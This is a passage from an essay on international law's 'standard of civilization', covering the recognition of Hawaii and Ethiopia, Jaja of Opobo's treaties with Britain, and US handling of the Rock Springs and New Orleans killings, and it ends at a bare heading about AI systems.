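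Lord Aberdeen, the British foreign secretary, told the Hawaiian envoys in June that Britain had no intention of keeping the islands. According to Transcend's *28 Nov 1946*, he had also insisted in the spring on the perfect equality of all foreigners there before the law, and had passed on complaints that the authorities treated British subjects too harshly. These demands were functional and moderate, and Westlake would have allowed a government to make the same demands of a European state.

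On November 28, 1843, Britain and France jointly declared Hawaii an independent state because it had "a government capable of providing for the regularity of its relations with foreign nations", as quoted in Mohawk Valley Museums' *This day in history*. This is the test that the functional reading describes, and the two powers applied it to a Polynesian kingdom half a century before Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan.

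In the same declaration, Britain and France promised "reciprocally" never to take possession of the islands. UK Parliament's *Declaration of Great Britain and France*, the official treaty record, lists only those two governments as parties, although Hawaii gained a great deal from the promise. The reciprocity was between two European rivals, neither of which wanted the other to have a naval base in the middle of the Pacific.

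Hawaii also accepted a limited form of extraterritoriality. Under its 1846 treaty with France, a Frenchman accused of a crime could be tried only by jurors whom the French consul had proposed and the Hawaiian government had accepted. The court remained Hawaiian, so the clause interfered far less than a consular court would have. Three years later, Hawaii protested that France had flagrantly violated the rights guaranteed in that treaty, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

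The United States had not signed the declaration of 1843, but a document of the U.S. Congress lists American messages and agreements of 1842, 1849, 1875 and 1887 that affirmed the Hawaiian kingdom's independence. In January 1893 a group of residents, mostly American and European, overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani while American marines were ashore, and in 1898 the United States annexed the islands. The kingdom had let foreigners prosper, since its foreign residents had grown rich and confident enough to replace its government. The annexation fits a wish for sugar, a naval base and control better than any judgment that Hawaii could not keep its agreements.

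Race mattered in Hawaii too, but the color line that Davis defended in 1862 excluded Black governments rather than all non-European ones. The United States had diplomats in Honolulu while it refused to send any to Port-au-Prince. Slavery strengthened the American objection to Black governments.

### Ethiopia's courts after Adwa

Ethiopia's rulers were Christian and able to defend themselves, which were both advantages under the old standard. In 1889 Emperor Menilek II signed a treaty with Italy that contained an ambiguous clause on relations between the two countries. Italy claimed the clause made Ethiopia a protectorate, and Menilek denied it. When an Italian army tried to enforce the claim, Ethiopia defeated it heavily at Adwa in 1896. Italy then recognized Ethiopia's "absolute independence".

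The other powers still made plans for Ethiopia without consulting it properly. In 1906, with Menilek in failing health, Britain, France and Italy agreed to preserve the country's integrity and to protect their own interests if it collapsed. As with Hawaii, the rivals made this promise to each other. Under the text published by the U.S. State Department, none of the three could intervene without the other two's agreement.

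In August 1906 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that no foreign power's subjects were exempt from Ethiopia's local courts (Hansard (1906)). France obtained an exemption two years later. Japan's foreign courts closed as the country reformed and armed, but Ethiopia became subject to foreign jurisdiction twelve years after it had beaten a European army and won recognition. Worse judging in Ethiopia is unlikely to explain the change.

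Ethiopia's 1908 treaty with France was mainly about trade. It limited duties on French goods to 10 percent and settled a dispute that had stopped work on the railway from Djibouti to Addis Ababa. Under Article 7, French consuls judged disputes among French citizens and protégés. An Ethiopian judge, in consultation with the consul, heard cases between French and Ethiopian parties under the law of the defendant. If the judge and consul disagreed, the emperor's court decided. According to Feyissa's translation from the Amharic in *European Extraterritoriality in Semicolonial Ethiopia*, the article was to last until Ethiopia had Europeanized its legal system. Other countries claimed the same terms through most-favored-nation clauses, and the privileges spread to Arab and Indian traders under French or British protection.

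Foreign jurisdiction in Ethiopia was mild compared with Britain's consular jurisdiction in Siam. A regular court for mixed cases did not open until 1922, and Ethiopian judges ran it. Feyissa tentatively suggests several reasons. Only about 5,000 Europeans lived in the country before the Italian invasion, and they had invested little. European governments active in the region preferred a colony to such an arrangement, and Menilek distrusted anything international. If the first reason is right, the strength of foreign jurisdiction depended on the size of the foreign stake, as it seems to have done in Shanghai. The quality of the local courts cannot explain the difference, since Ethiopia's judges had no formal training in European law yet were trusted far more than Siam's.

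### The League and slavery

Ethiopia applied to join the League of Nations on August 1, 1923. Four years earlier, American planners had assumed it did not belong there. According to *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States*, the British foreign secretary complained privately that "there will be no future ground for excluding anybody" if Ethiopia got in.

The League tested applicants with a questionnaire that a French delegate had drafted. It covered which states had recognized the applicant, whether it had a stable government and settled frontiers, whether it governed itself, and how it had behaved toward its international obligations. Gong saw these questions as a written version of the standard of civilization. The article on Ethiopia objects that they dealt less with a country's internal government than nineteenth-century lawyers had. The British found this inconvenient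 because they doubted that the government in Addis Ababa controlled its provinces, and the questionnaire gave them no easy place to raise the point.

Their doubts had substance. British consuls reported widespread slave raiding, some of it across the border into British colonies. Provincial governors received no money from the central government and let their soldiers loot. One consul wrote that nothing south of Addis Ababa was really Abyssinian, and that the peoples there could accuse Ethiopia of bullying them just as Ethiopia accused the powers. This criticism is fair, but it applies to other empires too. Ethiopia and France answered that Ethiopia's control of the provinces was not markedly worse than that of colonial governments elsewhere. British officials knew that slavery persisted in the League's mandates.

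In committee the Australian delegate defended the idea of degrees of civilization. Others called such a classification "unwise and dangerous" because it could revive prejudices of race and color. In the end Ethiopia signed a declaration, whose text is in Hansard for 1935. In it, Ethiopia undertook:

- to try to suppress slavery and the slave trade completely;
- to follow an existing convention on importing arms;
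- to give the League Council any information it required, and to consider the Council's recommendations on these obligations.

The Assembly admitted Ethiopia unanimously on September 28.

The legal scholar Rose Parfitt argues that Ethiopia passed every test in the questionnaire, and that making it accept special obligations anyway marked it as less than sovereign. But the powers with African territories had already accepted the rules on arms, and it was reasonable to ask a government whose subjects were being hunted to suppress slavery. The Council's standing right to make recommendations is harder to justify. The article itself argues that the League waived its formal criteria and admitted Ethiopia "on credit", hoping that membership would help it govern. The League had been just as lenient in 1921 with the Baltic states, whose supporters urged admission because the states were in difficulty.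 Their extra condition was a recommendation on protecting minorities.

The demand about slavery also looks odd beside Haiti's experience. Haiti abolished slavery for good in 1804, and the United States refused to recognize Haiti partly for that reason. The United States kept slavery until 1865 without losing its place in the family of nations.

### Invasion in 1935

League membership was useful at first. In 1925 Britain and Italy exchanged notes promising to support each other's demands for a dam at Lake Tana and a railway across Ethiopia. The regent, Ras Tafari, learned of the notes well afterwards and protested to the League. Both governments had to deny publicly that they meant to coerce him, which spoiled the plan.

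In 1935, shortly before invading Ethiopia, Mussolini's government sent the League Council a long memorandum describing the country as a slave state and failed colonial power that broke treaties and was unfit for League membership. In the House of Commons, Sir William Davison asked whether Ethiopia had forfeited its membership by failing to end slavery. The foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, replied that as far as he knew Ethiopia was doing its utmost, and that any complaint was a matter for the League.

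A committee of the Council's other members rejected the Italian case. It wrote that governments had known about Ethiopia's internal condition when they admitted it in 1923, and that disorder did not appear to have increased since. The Council had also never used its right to make recommendations on slavery, which weakened Italy's complaint that Ethiopia had ignored its special obligations.

This was a good legal answer, but it did not stop the invasion. Britain and France let the sanctions fail because they wanted to keep Italy friendly, and Council members did not publicize Italian gas attacks. By 1938 both countries had recognized Italian sovereignty over Ethiopia. Britain withdrew its recognition in November 1940, five months after Italy declared war on it.

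British forces restored the emperor, now called Haile Selassie, in 1941, and an agreement the next year gave foreign judges seats on Ethiopia's highest courts. Feyissa argues that European extraterritoriality there was strongest from then until about 1965, after Britain and the United States had given up their courts in China. This is a broad use of the term, since the courts belonged to the Ethiopian state, but Ethiopia had not chosen the judges freely, and European litigants gained from their presence.

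### What recognition secured

Losing independence is weak evidence of a racial hierarchy, because recognizing a state did not oblige anyone to defend it. European countries also lost territory when stronger powers agreed on it, as Romania did in 1878. Hawaii and Ethiopia kept their independence largely while rival powers restrained one another, and lost it when one power was ready to act and the others would not stop it. Recognition still helped Ethiopia. Haile Selassie could address the League Assembly in 1936, while rulers elsewhere in Africa had no such hearing when Europeans conquered them, and Ethiopia became a founding member of the United Nations.

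Race is easier to see in the terms on which non-European governments entered the family of nations. French planters claimed money for formerly enslaved people who had been free for thirty years, and American senators refused Black diplomats although they wanted treaties with the governments that would send them. Neither position depended on whether Haiti or Liberia could keep an agreement. The functional reading better explains the 1843 declaration on Hawaii and the 1923 questions about slave raiding in Ethiopia. Non-European governments could gain entry, but Haiti and Liberia paid more or waited longer than their conduct toward other states can explain.

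## African treaties and the Berlin Conference: able to cede land, unable to be protected

In the 1880s most African rulers received treaties from European governments but far less recognition than Liberia or Ethiopia obtained. On November 15, 1884, the British consul Edward Hewett sent home 39 such treaties in a single despatch, all with communities on or near the Niger and Benue rivers. The official register, UK Parliament's *Treaties (39) between Her Majesty and Various Tribes*, classes them as bilateral treaties of friendship.

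Britain wanted these treaties mainly to show to France and Germany. A ruler's promise to deal with no other European power means something only if he can bind his people. But when rulers cited the same treaties against Britain, officials treated the rulers as people under British authority whose reservations did not count. Critics of the standard emphasize this contradiction most. Lorimer had described some political communities as being in legal childhood, but English law protects children. A court will generally not enforce a contract against a minor, though the minor can enforce it against an adult. In Africa, Britain held rulers to the treaties but did not let them enforce the treaties against Britain.

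### What the powers agreed at Berlin

Bismarck hosted the Berlin Conference from November 15, 1884, to February 26, 1885. The German Foreign Office archive's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* lists fourteen participating states. They included the United States and the Ottoman Empire, which still had foreign courts on its own soil, but no African government. In an essay for HKW, Anghie treats the conference as an extreme case of exclusion because it opened Africa to commercial exploitation with no Africans present.

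Two articles of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* dealt with new claims on the African coast. Under Article 34, a state that took land there or assumed a protectorate had to notify the other signatories, so that they could "make good any claims of their own". Article 35 obliged such a state to set up enough authority in the coastal regions it occupied to protect existing rights and, where the powers had agreed on it, free trade. Neither article required a treaty with the inhabitants or their consent. The American delegate, John Kasson, suggested a wider rule based on voluntary consent, but the conference did not adopt it.

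The drafters could write a rule requiring a state's consent, as they did in Article 1. It extended free trade from the Congo basin to the Indian Ocean, but in the territory of any "independent Sovereign State" in that eastern zone, free trade applied only if the state approved. The articles on the Niger opened the river, its branches and its outlets to the merchant ships of all nations and forbade exclusive navigation privileges for companies or individuals, with no similar requirement for consent.

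The powers also bound themselves in Article 6 to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes" in the Congo region, to improve their moral and material well-being, and to help suppress slavery. They made this promise to one another, and the Act gave no African ruler a way to invoke it.

### Jaja's treaty of December 1884

Lobban's *Removing Rulers in the Niger Delta, 1887–1897* (2021) follows three rulers who signed Hewett's standard treaty. The best documented is Jaja, king of Opobo, in what is now southern Nigeria. Born about 1821, he was a slave in the house of the king of Bonny before he became a rich trader and founded Opobo in 1870. He bought palm oil from producers inland, sold it to Europeans at the coast, and kept the two from trading directly. In 1873 Britain recognized him as king in a treaty that barred European trading posts from Opobo and closed the river to traders above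 a certain point.

Hewett set out in May 1884, before the Berlin Conference, with printed forms. The Foreign Office wanted the chiefs of the Niger delta to acknowledge a "nominal Protectorate" and to promise not to cede land to any other government. Under the standard form:

- the Queen extended her "gracious favour and protection" to the ruler;
- the ruler made no agreements with foreign powers without British consent;
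- he acted on the consul's advice in matters of justice, government and commerce;
- the consul judged British subjects and settled disputes between the ruler and foreign traders;
- traders of all nations could do business anywhere in his territory.

Jaja asked what "protection" meant. Hewett replied on July 1, 1884, that the Queen "does not want to take your country or your markets" and that protection would leave the country under Jaja's government (in *Opobo Since 1870*, a 1991 collection of documents by the Nigerian scholar S. O. Jaja). Jaja still signed only the first two clauses. He signed the full treaty on December 19, while the delegates were meeting in Berlin, but struck out the article on free trade.

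Fofana (2024) points out that legal scholars have generally overlooked how Africans saw their treaties with Europeans and have blamed a lack of sources. But the evidence for Opobo is good. Jaja evidently believed he had handed over his foreign relations but kept his government and markets, and the consul's letter gave him good reason to think so.

Other rulers may have understood much less. In *Robert Lewis to Frederick Chesson, 8 January 1886*, Lewis claimed that the Herero ruler, in what is now Namibia, learned only the next day that he had accepted German protection. Lewis was hostile to the Germans, so his word alone is not enough to establish this.

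### What Britain did with it

Britain successfully used the treaties to support its claims against rival European powers. On June 5, 1885, the British government announced in the London Gazette that the coast from Lagos to the Rio del Rey was under the Queen's protection by virtue of "certain Treaties" and "other lawful means". This gave the other powers the notice that Article 34 required. The treaty with Opobo was also published in a collection of Britain's treaties with "Foreign Powers", according to the catalogue entry for *Treaty with King and Chiefs of Opobo*.

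Chiefs in the Cameroons had petitioned for an English government in 1879, but by the time Hewett was ready to sign a treaty with them, the Germans had already done so. On July 12, 1884, Kings Bell and Akwa of Douala signed a treaty with the agents of two German trading firms. It called the signatories "independent Kings and Chiefs". According to Aitken's *Treaty of Protection with Chiefs of Cameroon Coast (1884)*, the treaty's terms were deliberately ambiguous and hid the German intention to take the territory and control its trade routes.

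Private companies collected treaties too. In June 1885 the ruler of Gandu transferred to the National African Company "my entire rights, absolutely" over land on both sides of the Niger and the Benue, up to ten hours' journey inland (*National African Company and Gandu*). Anyone who accepted his signature had, to be consistent, to accept that African rulers had legal capacity.

Jaja's trouble began when the British merchants at Opobo agreed on a maximum price for palm oil. He broke their cartel by giving his trade to one of them, Miller Brothers of Glasgow. The others tried to buy directly from producers inland, and Jaja turned back their white agents and flogged the African ones.

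In 1886 Hewett fined Jaja for breaking the treaty of 1873. The Foreign Office noticed that this treaty allowed Jaja to keep traders out, and decided that the treaty of 1884 had replaced it. The foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, then told him that no chief could obstruct trade for his own benefit. Jaja had lost the protection of the old treaty, and the deletion he had made in the new one had no effect. *Treaties as Technologies of Empire* (2026), a Chicago dissertation, finds a similar pattern across the British Empire, where rulers kept formal sovereignty while successive treaties reduced their autonomy.

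The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, read the papers in August 1887 and sided with Jaja on most of the legal questions. He considered Jaja "evidently sovereign or suzerain" of Ohambele, the inland market in dispute, and thought he could forbid trade with Europeans there. But he also thought Britain could stop Jaja from blocking a natural waterway that led to other people's land. Hewett had proposed to invite Jaja aboard a warship and carry him off. Salisbury wrote that in other places people would call this "kidnapping", and he arranged a naval inquiry.

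On September 12 the acting consul, Harry Johnston, telegraphed for permission to remove Jaja. His telegram reached London ten minutes after the Foreign Office had sent one approving his earlier conduct, and Johnston took that approval as permission. He invited Jaja to a meeting and promised in writing that "no restraint whatever will be put upon you". When Jaja came, a gunboat had its guns trained on his followers, and Johnston gave him an hour to choose between trial in Accra and war.

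Rear-Admiral Walter Hunt-Grubbe held the inquiry there in November. He found no proof that Jaja had barred trade to Ohambele, but held him responsible for a barrier across a creek, where Jaja's men had stood by and been "the reverse of friendly". He also found that Jaja had failed to carry out the treaty of 1884 loyally, citing among other grounds that Jaja had sent envoys to London without the consul's permission, though the Foreign Office had received them. He did not address the treaty article that Jaja had struck out. He recommended at least five years' exile, and Jaja died in 1891 on the way home.

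The Foreign Office's lawyers saw that Jaja might sue, since Johnston had acted without authority. The government's Law Officers advised that if ministers ratified the removal, it would become an act of state, which an English court would not review. Ministers ratified it in April 1888. As a foreigner, Jaja therefore had no claim in a British court, even though Britain had exiled him for ignoring a consul's advice, much as if he were a subject. Salisbury admitted privately that nobody could defend the deportation "according to European notions of good faith".

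Nana Olomu, who traded on the Benin River, had also refused the free-trade article of the 1884 treaty. Ten years later Britain tried him for levying war to avoid carrying out that treaty. The judge was the consul-general, Claude MacDonald, a career soldier with no legal training, and the charge sheet cited a rule about offenses by "any British subject". Lobban writes that by then the official view was that a protectorate in an "uncivilised country" gave the protecting power whatever jurisdiction it needed.

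### The jurists' explanations

Westlake took the most careful position. He held that what he called an uncivilized tribe could grant by treaty only the rights it understood and exercised, such as property or permission to settle. Its chief could not transfer sovereignty in the European sense, so his signature alone did not give a European state title to the country. His position is at least consistent, and it would have voided many European claims. It would also have helped Jaja, who understood trade well and had refused to sign it away.

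Oppenheim's account best supports the functional reading. He thought that the African chiefs who signed these treaties headed tribes, not states, so their agreements did not create true protectorates. European states used the agreements to keep one another out. A treaty gave its holder a provisional claim, much as discovery did, until it occupied the land. On this view, there is no contradiction in accepting a chief's cession while denying him protection, because his mark was evidence in a dispute between Europeans and did not imply that he had rights.

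The General Act supports Oppenheim, since it required notice to other powers and did not mention consent. The race for the Cameroons supports him too. An agreed way of settling claims was also better for everyone, including Africans, than a European war over the Niger. Johnston later defended his conduct at Opobo in similar terms, saying that a monopoly there "would have vitiated our engagements with foreign Powers".

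But besides keeping rivals out, Hewett's form required the ruler to follow the consul's advice and open his markets, and Britain punished Jaja and Nana for disobeying. If the treaties were only notices to other Europeans, they could not bind the rulers who signed them. If they did bind the rulers, Britain should also have been bound by the changes those rulers had made to the text. The tribal label does not fit Opobo well either. Jaja had a treaty recognizing him as king, collected duties from European ships and sent envoys to a foreign government.

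The number of treaties is poor evidence of reciprocity for the same reason. Keene (2024), in *Treaty-making projects and the rise of the everyday treaty*, dates a dramatic increase in treaty-making to the nineteenth century. That increase need not mean that more governments could rely on one another's word. Hewett's 39 treaties show that a consul with a stack of forms could add to the total without establishing such reliance.

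### Two monopolies

The penalty went beyond what Salisbury's limited complaint called for. If Jaja had blocked a waterway, Britain could have cleared it, fined him and negotiated over the rest. The Foreign Office had told the admiral to do roughly this if Jaja had only restricted trade in his own territory. Britain instead removed the king and opened all his markets. The lawyer Sir William Geary, whose article on the case S. O. Jaja reprints, thought Britain should have compensated Jaja, as it had once paid slave-trading chiefs a subsidy for giving up their business.

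Geary compared Opobo with the Royal Niger Company, which had been called the National African Company until 1886. Its royal charter, printed in The Gazette, forbade it to set up any trade monopoly. According to Geary, it created one anyway, wider and more profitable than Jaja's, and received compensation when the government ended the charter in 1899. Geary plainly admired Jaja, but the Foreign Office had noticed a similar inconsistency at the time. It pointed out in a memorandum that the Liverpool traders were backing African middlemen against the Niger Company while trying to break Jaja for doing the same thing.

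The treatment of Opobo therefore fails the test of proportion and mostly points to greed. British merchants were on both sides of the quarrel, and the prime minister was willing to apply international law to a Black king. Yet the consuls' contempt for an "upstart", in Hewett's word, and the doctrine about uncivilized countries made it much easier to take what the merchants wanted. The gain was small, since by 1893 the European firms had abandoned their trading posts at Ohambele as a useless expense. The chiefs of Opobo told a British vice-consul they were pleased to have the markets to themselves again.

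### Lagos and Bakassi

British judges did sometimes enforce such a treaty for the people it concerned. In 1861 King Docemo agreed to "give, transfer" and "grant" Lagos to the Queen (*Treaty with Lagos, 1861*). Sixty years later the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, ordered compensation for a chief named Tijani, as trustee of his community's land. Ibhawoh (2013) reports in *Cultural Negotiations and Treaty Making* that the judges held Docemo had ceded sovereignty on the understanding that Britain would fully respect the inhabitants' property. The ruling became a precedent well beyond Africa. But it protected land, not self-government, and Tijani could bring his case because Lagos had become a colony with British courts. No court would hear Jaja, although he had kept more of his sovereignty on paper.

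In 2002 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria over the Bakassi peninsula, which Britain had agreed in 1913 lay on Germany's side of the border. According to the *Dissenting opinion of Judge Koroma*, Nigeria argued that Britain had no power to give the land away, because the treaty of protection signed by the kings and chiefs of Old Calabar in 1884 had not transferred sovereignty to Britain. The majority held that the law of the time allowed Britain to cede the land, and awarded Bakassi to Cameroon.

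## The United States: violence against Chinese and Italian residents

The United States kept its own courts in China because it did not trust Chinese justice with American lives and property. In 1885 and 1891 mobs in the United States killed foreigners, local authorities punished nobody, and the national government said it could not compel them to act. On the functional reading of the standard, such failures should have put the country's standing in question.

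### Rock Springs, September 2, 1885

Rock Springs was a coal-mining settlement in Wyoming, then a federal territory. Chinese miners had worked there since 1875 and numbered about four hundred by 1885. They earned the same rate per ton as white miners but would not join their strikes. Many of the white miners belonged to the Knights of Labor, a national union.

On the morning of September 2, two white miners beat Chinese miners they found working in an underground room that the two men thought was theirs. In the afternoon armed men marched on the Chinese quarter, shot people as they fled and set fire to the houses. China's minister in Washington, Cheng Tsao Ju, reported in a note to Secretary of State Thomas Bayard, published as *Cheng Tsao Ju to Mr. Bayard*, that the mob had killed 28 Chinese, wounded 15, and destroyed or stolen property worth $147,748.74.

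China's consul in San Francisco, F. A. Bee, went to investigate. A railroad employee told him that nearly all the killers could be identified, since they had acted in daylight and hidden nothing. But the justice of the peace who had some of them arrested, like them, belonged to the Knights of Labor, and he released them on bail of $500 each. He was also the coroner, and at the inquest he heard one witness, who established only that the victims were dead. The jury declared that it did not know their nationality. The grand jury later refused to indict anyone.

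Bee was working for China, but the American government did not dispute his account. Bayard called the inquest a "wretched travesty", and President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the proceedings were "a ghastly mockery of justice". Cheng thanked the president for sending federal troops to Rock Springs after the massacre, since he was sure they had prevented more deaths.

### What the United States had asked of China

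Cheng asked for the punishment of the killers, full compensation, and protection for Chinese people elsewhere in the country. He knew what answer to expect from the State Department. After a mob attacked Chinese residents of Denver in 1880, the department had said that the Constitution left such crimes to Colorado and that the victims had the same remedies as the state's own citizens.

He replied that Wyoming was a Territory under federal authority, with no state government. He then cited what American diplomats had demanded in China when the victims were American. If the United States owed nothing for mob violence, he wrote, China should be free to "accept and practice the same principle".

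His staff had compiled the examples from the American government's own publications. In 1858 China paid the United States $735,258.97 to settle American citizens' claims, many of them for losses to rioters and robbers, without examining the evidence. In 1870 a crowd in Tianjin killed the French consul and more than a dozen others. Three months later the American minister and his colleagues told the Chinese government that its response was "utterly unsatisfactory". China executed nineteen people, sentenced twenty-six more to army service, paid for the damage and apologized to France.

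The United States also made demands on China over much smaller incidents. In 1873 an American missionary named Corbett settled about 130 miles from the nearest treaty port, where villagers stoned him twice and looted his house after he fled. The American consul went to the port of Chefoo, followed by a naval vessel, and stayed until a court there had sentenced four men to beatings with bamboo and ordered payment of 380 taels. In 1881 the American minister sent the head of China's foreign office a formal note about thefts totaling $73.

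An advocate chose these cases. The State Department had also rejected claims, including one for $14,000 from a man who had lost two teeth in a riot in Shanghai, and the United States had returned the unspent part of the money from 1858. Tianjin was also legally a graver offense than Rock Springs, because the dead included a consul. But Corbett was a private person, and American diplomats still treated the theft of his goods as a matter between the two governments.

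### Bayard's reply

The House Committee on Foreign Affairs printed Bayard's answer of February 18, 1886, in *Providing Indemnity to Certain Chinese Subjects*. He accepted Cheng's facts but denied "emphatically" that the United States owed anything. He wrote that no official had taken part in the attack and that both the attackers and the victims were foreigners. He added that Rock Springs was a remote settlement with almost no police, that the Chinese had gone there by choice, and that Wyoming in practice governed itself as a state did.

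Bayard also denied that the treaties were reciprocal, because Americans could live only in certain Chinese ports and for certain purposes, while Chinese residents could travel and work anywhere in the United States. In the treaty of 1844, he said, China had refused to compensate Americans for stolen property if its officials could not catch the robbers. He read the text fairly, but the United States had collected such payments anyway.

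His best argument was the functional one, that Chinese residents could use American courts on the same terms as citizens, and sometimes on better terms. Chinese people whom a mob had driven out of Eureka, California, were suing the city in federal court for $132,000, whereas a Californian would have had to sue in state court. China had no courts that both sides accepted as competent to hear a foreigner's claim, so Americans there could only ask their diplomats for help.

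That explains why American claims in China went through consuls. It does not support Bayard's position on Rock Springs, where the local court had failed completely, as he admitted when he wrote of the "gross and shameful failure" of the authorities. He also argued that the Chinese had aroused prejudice by keeping apart. Westlake, by contrast, treated the separate way of life of Europeans in Asia as a reason to give them separate courts.

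The United States had also made China a specific promise in the treaty of 1880. In return for being allowed to restrict the immigration of Chinese laborers, it agreed to "exert all its power" to protect those already in the country. Cheng argued that this promise increased the American obligation to protect them. Bayard answered that it gave the Chinese the same rights as other foreigners and no more.

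Bayard nevertheless suggested that Congress might pay for the lost property out of generosity, but not for the deaths. Cleveland passed the suggestion on to Congress, warning that the payment would be "wholly gratuitous" and would set no precedent. The House committee recommended the payment, and China received the money in 1887. Bayard's note *Mr. Bayard to Mr. Chang Yen Hoon* records that the Chinese legation returned $480.75 that October because it had discovered that one claim had been submitted twice.

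There was already a partial precedent. In 1851 a mob in New Orleans wrecked Spanish property, including the consulate, after Spain executed Americans who had joined an invasion of Cuba. The secretary of state, Daniel Webster, held that Spain's consul deserved compensation but that private Spaniards had only the same rights as American citizens. Congress then paid both, including about $71,000 to twenty-two private individuals, while denying any obligation to do so. Bayard distinguished the case because the mob had insulted Spain's flag and because the queen of Spain had recently pardoned some of the American invaders, but these facts had little to do with the losses of private Spaniards.

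### New Orleans, March 14, 1891

Forty years after the Spanish riot, a jury in New Orleans failed to convict any of the Italians on trial for the murder of the city's police superintendent, David Hennessy. The next day, March 14, 1891, a crowd broke into the prison and killed eleven men.

The Italian consul checked the passports and papers of the dead and sent the results to an American official in a letter published as *Consul Corte to Mr. Grant*. Three of the men were certainly subjects of the king of Italy. A fourth had arrived in 1888 and supposedly declared his intention to become an American. One was American by birth, and another had been naturalized in 1868. Corte counted the rest as Italian because their American papers were defective, and some bore the signatures of men who could not write.

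Italy asked for an official assurance that the guilty would be brought to justice, and for recognition that it was owed an indemnity. It withdrew its minister when it got no satisfaction. *Mr. Blaine to Marquis Imperiali*, a letter of April 1 from Secretary of State James Blaine, answered that no president could promise a foreign government that people would be punished before a jury had tried them. He was right, but Italy said it wanted only a prosecution, and Blaine could not promise that either, as The Spectator reported on April 18. If Louisiana's courts had jurisdiction, the federal government could only urge the governor to act.

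The Italian prime minister, the Marquis di Rudinì, replied that a duty any other government would consider simple was apparently "impossible to the Federal Government". He asked whether treaties with the United States should depend on individual states that answered to no foreign country. A New Orleans grand jury indicted none of the killers. It reported in May that the raid was "directly traceable" to a miscarriage of justice in the verdict, according to the blog Writers of Wrongs.

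Some officials were open about their prejudice. The American, a magazine published in Rome, quotes a letter in which the mayor, Joseph Shakspeare, described southern Italians as "the most idle, vicious and worthless people among us." According to Commonweal, his committee on secret societies wanted Congress to bar immigrants from Sicily and southern Italy as it had barred the Chinese.

Bunk's *The First Columbus Day Was Born of Violence and Political Calculation* recounts that President Benjamin Harrison agreed in April 1892 to pay the survivors of three victims who were Italian citizens. Blaine had been more forthcoming than Bayard from the start, accepting that Italy could claim an indemnity if the mob had violated its treaty rights. One reason was legal, since the Italians had died in Louisiana's custody. China's weakness may also have made it easier to refuse its claims, but the letters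 do not show whether it did.

### The minimum standard of treatment

Lawyers call the rule at issue in these disputes the minimum standard of treatment. Under this rule, a state owes every foreigner it admits basic protection of life, liberty and property, and access to its courts, even if it treats its own citizens worse. A state that falls below this standard owes compensation to the foreigner's government. The claim for compensation leaves the state's courts in place and assumes that the state will continue to use them.

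Some governments preferred a rival rule, national treatment, under which a foreigner can ask only for what citizens get. Roth's *The Minimum Standard of International Law Applied to Aliens* (1949) traces both this rule and the minimum standard. When Britain claimed damages for its subjects after the Italian upheavals of 1849, the Austrian minister Schwarzenberg answered that no civilized nation would give foreigners privileges its own people lacked. Russia refused to arbitrate because doing so would imply that Schwarzenberg might be wrong. Latin American lawyers later made national treatment their doctrine, arguing that any higher standard favored strong countries, whose citizens were the ones with money abroad.

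Webster and Bayard relied on national treatment when foreigners made claims on the United States. In 1938, when Mexico took farmland from Americans and pointed out that it was treating its own citizens the same way, Secretary of State Cordell Hull answered that equal treatment was not enough. Changing sides like this was common. At a conference in The Hague in 1930, China's delegate argued that a foreigner had to accept local conditions as he accepted the weather. Seventeen countries supported his position, and twenty-one, including all the great powers present, opposed it.

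For the United States, the choice between these two rules mattered less than the absence of any other. Roth notes that Western states left the treatment of one another's citizens to each country's own law, but in Turkey and eastern Asia they demanded that their citizens live under the same conditions as at home, often through capitulations. The same fear for a foreigner's safety could therefore lead to a demand for compensation in one country and a foreign court in another.

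### Isolated failures

A defender of the functional reading can reply that compensation and foreign courts were remedies for different problems. The United States had courts that usually worked and a few that had failed, whereas China's whole legal system was unfamiliar to foreigners and, in their eyes, unreliable. On this view, occasional failures justified compensation but not foreign courts.

This reply is partly persuasive. The army reached Rock Springs, and federal officials helped China's consuls collect evidence against the attackers. Bayard wrote that officials in Washington Territory had recently shed blood to defend Chinese residents of Seattle. Consular courts were also no remedy for mob violence, because a Chinese consul's court in Wyoming would have had no power over the white miners. Americans attacked in China likewise had to rely on Chinese judges to punish their attackers.

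New Orleans is different because the foreigners were the defendants. A local jury acquitted them or came close to it, and they died in a local prison. Europeans cited this same danger when they refused to let Chinese or Ottoman judges try their countrymen. An Italian consular court would have kept the men in its custody. Yet Italy demanded only the prosecution of the killers and an indemnity, neither of which would have limited Louisiana's right to try Italians.

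Similar failures occurred elsewhere. HarpWeek's *The Anti-Chinese Hysteria of 1885-1886* counts 34 towns in California, three in Oregon and four in Nevada where people harassed, attacked or expelled the Chinese. Within weeks of Rock Springs, Cheng reported in *Mr. Cheng Tsao Ju to Mr. Bayard* that citizens in Seattle had killed three Chinese residents and burned the homes of others. When the Chinese consul general telegraphed the governor of California about a mob in Sutter County, the governor replied that the sheriff had not told him help was needed. Lynchings of Italians also continued. The State Department's published papers include a file on *Lynching of Italians at Hahnville, La*, and the Italian embassy was still exchanging letters in 1900 about *Lynching of persons of Italian origin at Tallulah, La*.

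The refusals also had a common cause, which Blaine and his predecessors described themselves. The national government signed the treaties, but the states decided whether to punish people who broke them. By Oppenheim's account of what keeping a treaty requires, this was a gap in American law, similar to China's trouble with its local commanders in 1926. China's disorder was worse and affected far more kinds of cases. But three secretaries of state had cited the American gap in refusing China or Italy, so it was a feature of the American system rather than an accident.

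American diplomats sometimes saw less of a contrast with China. In 1875 the minister in Beijing, Benjamin Avery, described two attacks on Methodist missions as "quite sporadic", and no more a sign of conspiracy than "the acts of ruffianism against Chinese, which occur more frequently in the United States". He added that none of the attacks on Chinese had led to a diplomatic protest. C. W. Bradley, an American claims commissioner, had concluded that Americans in China did far more harm to the Chinese, through unpaid debts and other injuries, than Chinese pirates, thieves and debtors did to Americans.

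The functional reply therefore explains why foreigners could reasonably trust an American court with a contract, but not why years of unpunished killings left the country's standing untouched. American strength is one possible explanation, since neither China nor Italy could have imposed a consul's court on Louisiana. But Uruguay was weak and had also escaped foreign courts, so strength was not the only thing that protected a member. Prejudice against the victims cannot be the whole explanation either, because Italy was a European power and, like China, did not question American jurisdiction. The leniency seems to have depended mainly on which state had failed to punish the killings.

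## Legibility as a condition for cooperation with AI systems

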